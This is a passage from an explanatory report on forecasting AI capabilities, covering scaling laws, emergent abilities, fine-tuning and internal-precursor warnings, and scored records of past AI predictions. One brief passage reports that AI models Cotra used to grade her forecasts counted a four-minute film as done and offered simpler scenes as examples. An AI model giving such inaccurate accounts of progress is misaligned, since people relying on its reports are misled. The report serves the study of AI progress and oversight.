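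Such a plan needs a trigger, and Egan and colleagues would use CAISI's tests of the newest models, because an ability that appears in a frontier model usually reaches cheaper ones soon afterwards. Officials would then not have to trust a forecast of which year AI will become dangerous, though they would still have to trust that they can learn something about next year's models by testing this year's.

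## Whether tests on today's models predict what later models can do

Trend forecasters, sceptics and planners disagree about three things that evidence could settle:

- whether anyone can tell from earlier models what later ones will be able to do,
- whether forecasters have in fact predicted it, and
- whether institutions respond in time.

AI developers have tried for years to predict what later models can do, because they want to know what an expensive training run will produce before they pay for it. They have become fairly good at predicting how well a model will do on a test that earlier models can partly pass. It is harder to predict when some model will reach a given score, and harder still to predict a kind of ability that nobody has thought to test for.

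### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its measure of error is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 1.61 for a probability of 20% and 0.69 for 50%. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

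A scaling law predicts the loss from the resources used in training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other constants come from the fit. With the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should reach a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times as large takes 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing power, divided the same way, lowers it only to 1.75.

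Developers can fit a formula to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one quite accurately, but only while they keep using the same methods and the same kind of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of different years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, and a formula fitted in 2019 accounts for neither gain.

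Small runs can also make a new method look worse than it is. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A developer who tried it only on small models might drop it, and then be surprised when a rival used it in a large model.

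### Sudden abilities

Even a perfect prediction of the loss leaves open what the model will be able to do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the answer is right only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will solve

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

of such problems. At 97% per step it will solve 0.97^20, or about 54%. At 70% it will solve fewer than one in a thousand. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see nothing for a long time and then a leap, although the accuracy per step had risen steadily throughout.

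In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues named such leaps "emergent abilities" and listed 137 of them. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this as the most widely used definition. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

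Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the leaps came from how researchers scored the tests. Many of the tests gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right, as in the 20-step example. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for partly correct sums, arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of jumping.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave two answers to this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They scored models by the probability assigned to the correct answer, a smooth measure, and still found a sudden rise on two well-known tests, one of exam questions and one of common sense. They also pointed out that the outcome people care about is often all or nothing. For example, a hacker who completes only 19 of the 20 steps needed for a break-in does not gain access.

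Schaeffer's argument still helps forecasters where it applies, because it means that something measurable improves before the ability appears. In the example, a forecaster who had watched the accuracy per step climb to 90% could extrapolate to 97% and predict the 54% success rate. The prediction would be fragile, though, because an error of two points in the accuracy per step would change the result a lot.

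A forecaster can also measure very low success rates directly. Berti and colleagues list a method called PassUntil, in which the model attempts a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. With an 80% chance of getting each step right, the model in the example solves about 1.2% of problems. A test with 50 problems and one attempt at each would more likely than not produce no successes, while 10,000 attempts would produce about 115. The method works only if the weak model sometimes succeeds and somebody can check all the attempts.

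Some leaps in ability appear to be real. Berti and colleagues report that when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the scores can fall into two groups, one for models that have the ability and one for models that don't. As models get larger, more of the runs land in the group with the ability, so the average score rises smoothly even though the scores of individual runs don't. A company that trains its largest model only once can therefore learn little from the average about whether that model will have the ability.

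### Training a weaker model to show a later ability

A known weakness of failed tests is that a model may gain the missing ability with more training. Snell and colleagues used this to make forecasts. They fine-tuned models that did no better than chance on a task, meaning they trained them further on examples of it, and some began to succeed. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still learn the task.

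They described each result with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

score = b + s × max(L* − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss and L* is the loss at which the ability appears. A model with a loss above L* gets only the baseline score b, and below L* the score rises with slope s. The position of the bend depends on n, the number of training examples:

L* = c + k × (log n)^a

In an invented example, a is 1, k is 0.1, c is 1.8 and the logarithm is to base 10. With 10,000 examples the ability appears at a loss of 2.2, with 1,000 at 2.1, and with 100 at 2.0. Putting five examples in a prompt corresponds to n = 5, which gives 1.87. The forecast is therefore that models will manage the task without special training once their loss falls to 1.87, even if no existing model has reached that loss.

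Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made their predictions from saved copies of the smallest model and checked them against the two larger ones. The four tests covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss.

They then discarded the later copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. For the exam questions, the method gave a usable warning from a model trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model that had the ability. The factor was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. By contrast, OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's results on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its computing power, but those smaller models could already solve some of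 the problems.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a thousandfold increase takes three years, a 4.3-fold increase less than eight months, and a 1.9-fold increase just over three months. A typical American federal regulation takes two to three years, so the method would give regulators a useful head start on abilities that models already have in part, but not on those they lack completely.

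Only one attempt has been made to predict beyond the models then available. Even the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the models on these problems and predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The prediction remains unchecked because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

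They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend, and they suspect the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Still, a government testing office could use it to study a particular danger, such as one kind of hacking, by fine-tuning today's models on that skill and counting the examples they need to learn it. If the number falls from one generation of models to the next, the office has some warning. But it would also have made a model that is better at hacking, which it would need to guard.

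### A warning from inside the model

Another approach is to look inside a network during training for the parts of an ability. Howe did this for induction, the ability to use repetition in a text. If "Ms Okafor" appears once and "Ms" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Okafor". Earlier research had found that a simpler mechanism, a part of the network that looks back at the previous token, forms before induction does.

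Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting points, and 15 more in which induction could not form. Ten of the 15 were trained on text with no repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The rule was to raise an alarm as soon as the simpler mechanism passed a fixed strength.

The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before induction, about 85% of the way through the wait. The models acquired the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss got the order right just as often but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. None of the 15 blocked models set off a false alarm.

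Howe then looked for a case where the rule would fail. He designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without induction, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The simpler mechanism formed in all ten, so the rule wrongly predicted induction every time. Treating every good chess program as a step towards general intelligence is the same mistake, because a component that a larger ability needs may also be useful for something else.

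The repair was to require a second sign at the same moment, some early improvement at copying repeated text. That sign had been unreliable by itself, but the two together gave no false alarms and a longer median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe also found that the lead was not a fixed number of steps. Halving either of two training settings made it about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84% of the time to the ability, so a better forecast is

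time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

In a new test with the rule fixed in advance, all five models acquired the ability within the predicted range.

Howe shows that an internal precursor can give a real warning, and unusually, he counts the false alarms. He found none in 33 blocked runs for the repaired rule and for the simple rule where it worked, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. The method also requires a known mechanism, which researchers don't have for most dangerous abilities. If the alarm came at the same proportional point in a 100-day training run at a large company, it would come on day 84. The company could stop the run and investigate, but nobody outside it could do much in the remaining 16 days.

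### A score with a date

Neither of these methods gives a date. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which tried to predict what the best AI agents would score at the start of 2026. That forecast can now be compared with the outcome.

Their method has two steps. The first uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The ratings of the best models had risen in nearly a straight line over time, so Pimpale and colleagues extended the line. They then converted the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

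score = 1 / (1 + e^−(u × rating + v))

The values of u and v come from the results of existing models. Equal rises in the rating might take a score from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, so progress looks slower near the top even if models keep improving at the same rate.

The researchers first tested the method on 38 older models, fitting it to the earlier ones and predicting the later ones' scores on six benchmarks. The typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Some of these trials predicted only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the method would be over a year.

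The main forecast concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software that a model must fix. How well a model does depends partly on the tools and instructions people give it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools, while another team got it to solve 62.2% with more elaborate ones. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available.

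Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and scored 80.9%. The higher forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error and far closer than assuming that scores would stay at 62%. But near the top of the scale, a 6-point gap reflects a larger difference in the odds of solving a problem than it would in the middle. The forecast implied that these odds would rise about fourfold from their level at 62%, and they rose about 2.6-fold. Measured in log-odds, the S-curve's own scale, progress was roughly two-thirds of what the method predicted.

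The lower forecast, by contrast, was too low. The same Claude model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal set of tools. Developers had begun training models to work as agents, so elaborate tools added much less than before. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make both of their forecasts too low, but only the lower one was.

The forecasts also included dates for particular scores, which show how quickly the uncertainty grows. The expected date for agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That range is too wide to show whether a regulator that needs three years to respond should start now or could wait.

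### The speed-up in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its models' loss had changed since GPT-3.5. It measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use loss to compare models and agree on safety standards. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two contain the same information.)

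GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. The difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was smaller than the error of 0.1 that Snell and colleagues allowed for a successful prediction, although they measured loss on different text.

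Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. The scaling law gives no reason to expect this acceleration, because each further increase in computing power should lower the loss by less.

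Scaling laws predict the loss from a given amount of computing power and data, not from the date, so the speed-up doesn't refute them. But anyone who used a scaling law to forecast when a loss would be reached also had to guess how fast developers would add computing power and improve their methods. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in roughly three years at the old pace and in five or six months at the new one.

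Which pace to use depends on what caused the change. AI may be speeding up the research, in which case the new pace might last or increase. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum commentary, gw (2026) proposes instead that OpenAI failed for two years to build larger pretrained models that worked well, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce the same change in pace, but the gain from catching up would not be repeated. The loss in 2027 should help to decide between the two explanations, since it ought to fall more slowly if gw is right.

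Part of the contrast may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it would not explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

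### What the loss leaves out

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, though the company introduced reasoning models in that period. Those models improved through reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining, so someone who tracked only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

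A new method can break a capability trend while the loss stays flat. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, that frontier models' capability scores began rising about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived. The change appeared in OpenAI's models in 2024 but in Anthropic's only in late 2025. METR tentatively attributed Anthropic's later acceleration mostly to AI doing research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it came from the same improvement in training, a year later. If so, the acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is building its successors. Either way, a forecast that extended the trend from before 2024 would have been too low.

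In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He thinks loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but not a sufficient basis for limits on AI development, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

### Abilities nobody has named

All the methods that predict an ability start with a test for it. Snell and colleagues need examples of the task, Howe needs a mechanism to watch, and Pimpale and colleagues need a benchmark. A regulator worried about a particular kind of hacking can supply these things, but nobody can supply them for an ability that no one has imagined.

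Loss can be measured without a list of abilities, which is part of its appeal, but it doesn't show which abilities are coming. Pachocki wrote of the capabilities he expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 that "I don't know what those capabilities will be". In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he added that developers may not be testing for them today. When OpenAI's chart came out, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That is fair as a description of the exact numbers, though people had predicted some of the capabilities, including AI that does research mathematics.

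Pachocki proposes that developers set limits without knowing what lies beyond them. They would agree on a level of loss, combined with other measurements, and promise not to go past it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Like Danzig's advice, the proposal doesn't depend on predicting the next danger correctly, but it works only if that danger comes with a lower loss.

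Developers would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose one company's model treats a word as one token with a loss of 1.0, and another's splits it into two tokens with losses of 0.5 each. Both models predict the word equally well, but the second appears twice as good by loss per token. Measuring loss per word or per character would remove this problem.

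Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. Lorica explains that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much companies could gain this way. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, and abilities that nobody had tested for could still appear in models within the limit.

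## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores with a formula, but most people who forecast AI rely on judgement. Since 2022, several groups have recorded such forecasts and later scored them. Some predictions were too low and others too high. Skilled general forecasters underestimated AI in 2022, enthusiasts came close on most benchmarks for 2025, and several well-known promises about AI have come true late or not at all.

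### Forecasts made years ahead

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

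Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what then happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
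| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four rows favour the experts. The gold medal row does so by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to one, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one. That would be nearly decisive if the questions were independent, but all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly. If that one fact explains all the results, the four questions provide about as much evidence as one, and they favour the experts by only about 3 to one.

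Across all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. So general caution about new technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI.

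Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This gives some support to extrapolation, though less for AI than it may seem. The no-change rule would have given an AI no chance of winning a gold medal, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that never happened or quantities that change slowly.

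The institute also found that, so far, accurate forecasters don't hold different views about the dangers of the coming century than less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

One forecast from before the tournament did remarkably well. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted models that write notes to themselves before they answer, groups of AI agents that check one another's work, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He also predicted the American fight with China over chips, though he put it two years too late. He was wrong that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024 and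 that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political camps.

Kokotajlo told Collier he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. People also reread his 2021 story because so much of it came true, and few go back to the stories from that year that turned out wrong. One success is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works.

### Forecasts for the year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter publisher AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of the 421 participants with what happened.

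| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
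| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The worst, for Cybench, was 20 points too low. Some forecasters expected AI companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Others said the test was hard without looking at how fast scores were rising.

The error on revenue was larger, partly because the starting figure used an old number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, and many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. Even from the right starting figure, they would have predicted $19.2 billion at most.

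They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI had removed that category in April, which can happen when a forecast depends on how a company rates its own products.

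Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, made similar mistakes about the world outside the benchmarks. She reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had forecast revenue of about $17 billion and somewhat overestimated public concern. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also name public attention as their biggest error in *AI 2027*. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it.

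Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, collected public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated what AI would be able to do. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. Taylor warns that the sample is biased because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make bold predictions.

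Two of these forecasts came true late, at least in part. Claude accounted for over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's securities filing, as Infobae reported in October 2026. That was a year after Amodei's deadline, and at only one company. A mathematician working with Anthropic's model rather than OpenAI's resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, less than eleven months after McLau's deadline.

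Bad timing is also the most common fault in a much longer record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. It grades 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Among the predictions made up to 2024, those about companies and products did best (75% with half credit), and those about geopolitics and investment did worst (38% each). In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

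It is hard to tell whether 48% is good, because the predictions come without probabilities. If the authors gave each one an even chance, they judged their own uncertainty very well, but if they were 80% sure of each, they were badly overconfident. They also decide for themselves what counts as a partial hit, and rated five of the ten predictions from 2025 that way.

### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra forecast what AI would be able to do in five areas by the end of the year. For each area she chose an easier task, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing, and a harder one, which she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

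| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
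| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought it was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

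Her probabilities allow a rough check of her estimate. They imply 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 successes by the end of December. About 60% of the period had passed by 13 August, so a steady pace would have produced three. There were four, counting two doubtful cases, the story game and the paper. That is a third more than expected, which fits her estimate, but the difference is only one task.

Whether AI could write the paper was in doubt because some people told Cotra that it could find the proofs but could not explain them well enough. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, posted in October, have since weakened that objection. Planning the wedding means dealing with caterers, photographers and a hundred guests over many months, and Cotra expected AI's unreliability and poor judgement to matter most there.

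Cotra had also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done. When she asked for the best examples, the models returned simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon has held up better than the much higher one she gave in March in Planned Obsolescence. In January she gave a 60% chance to a range of 15 to about 40 hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours is well inside it.

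### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* is a scenario that its writers grade by comparing its pace with that of real events. In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on this measure real progress was a third as fast as the scenario's.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, averaged over the categories of prediction. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

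The choice of average matters a lot. Seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected, and the median of all 15 is 84%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those months become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which puts the start of that process in December 2027. At 84% they become 25 months, and it starts in May.

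The graders' changes of mind also affected the result. They gave AI's effect on the speed of software research a score of only 17%, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was when the scenario began, as one of them explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate matched the path the graders' model had produced, but grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained a mistake.

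*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) regraded the scenario and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This time the grading left out older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had been far too fast, so some of the improvement may come from the change in the list. The update also noted that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

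Both grades predate METR's study of Anthropic, which suggested that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Research speed had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions in February, so a grade given today would probably be higher.

A similar scorecard for Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays was written about 18 months before the end of 2027 and left open his forecast of AGI by that year. It found that the AI companies' revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. That revenue was still far above what AI Digest's forecasters had expected.

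The August update also made the authors' future forecasts harder to score. These forecasts now give the dates when milestones would arrive if developers went as fast as technically feasible, so if governments slow AI down, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong.

### How a good score can mislead

Forecasters who answered AI Digest's survey late had an easier task, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Someone who waited for this news and then predicted no further progress would have missed the final SWE-bench score by 9.2 points, while the survey's median forecast missed it by 7.1. On FrontierMath, the same no-progress forecast would have been off by 16.7 points, while the median was off by less than one. The median's accuracy on FrontierMath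 is therefore much better evidence of skill than its accuracy on SWE-bench.

Several forecasts of the same thing can also look like more evidence than they are. Pimpale and colleagues, AI Digest's forecasters and *AI 2027* all overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Their errors reflect one surprise on one benchmark, so they give little reason to think that forecasters overestimate AI progress in general.

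Forecasters need questions with clear answers, and these tend to be about tasks that AI is good at. Cotra acknowledges this about her own ten questions, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not how much better, since a small rise in the score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. A forecast within a few points of the actual score may therefore still have misjudged how much more useful the models would become.

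The people who volunteer for such surveys are unusual. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of its forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, but those who expected such machines only after 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, so one year of scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the future.

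### Whether AGI is two decades away or two years

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that

- outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation,
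- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each, and
- costs at most five times as much as human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. On the same assumption, the experts give a 25% chance that AGI arrives before 2039, which makes their overall chance by then about 20%.

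AI developers name much earlier dates. In Taylor's 2025 collection, Anthropic expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI will probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave an even chance of AGI by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI", his term, before 2028 at more than 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

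Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Anthropic described systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, while the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI outperformed professionals in 95 of 100 occupations by 2029 but didn't do so in the last five until 2050, the developers and the panel could both be right.

The panel's forecasts have already proved too slow in mathematics and software. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts answered in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 months later. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040, but if the experts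 had spread that chance evenly over the years, they would have given only about a 5% chance of success that soon.

Software advanced even faster, nearly reaching the panel's year-end forecast before the survey had closed. In the spring of 2026, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

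The experts disagree with one another, however. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Their answers can also be misread. In an earlier survey, Murphy and colleagues asked them to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, and the average answer gave 23% to "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as the chance of rapid progress, then changed its description after critics objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. If everyone is sure that about a quarter of the panel will say "rapid", the average answer will be about 25%, even if nobody expects "rapid" to be the majority view.

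Small differences in wording can also decide whether a forecast has come true. In mid-2026, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count even after publication, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

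These records give reasons to correct both sides' forecasts. Panels of experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in mathematics and on software benchmarks, so their dates for AGI may also be too late. Developers have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also need investors, and Amodei's forecast about code came true a year late even at his own company. Nobody can calculate the size of either correction from these results, because almost none of the scored questions measured whether AI can do a whole job in law, accounting or management, and the tournament found no link between accuracy over three years and views about the rest of the century.

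The developers' forecasts will be easier to check, because Anthropic's date is within the next few months and Altman's is January 2029. The panel's date is 2050, but some of its nearer forecasts could prove wrong much sooner. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. If AI does this in 2027, the panel will again have underestimated how fast AI improves at software, though it could still be right about the other occupations in its definition.

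## Whether institutions were ready when AI learned to hack

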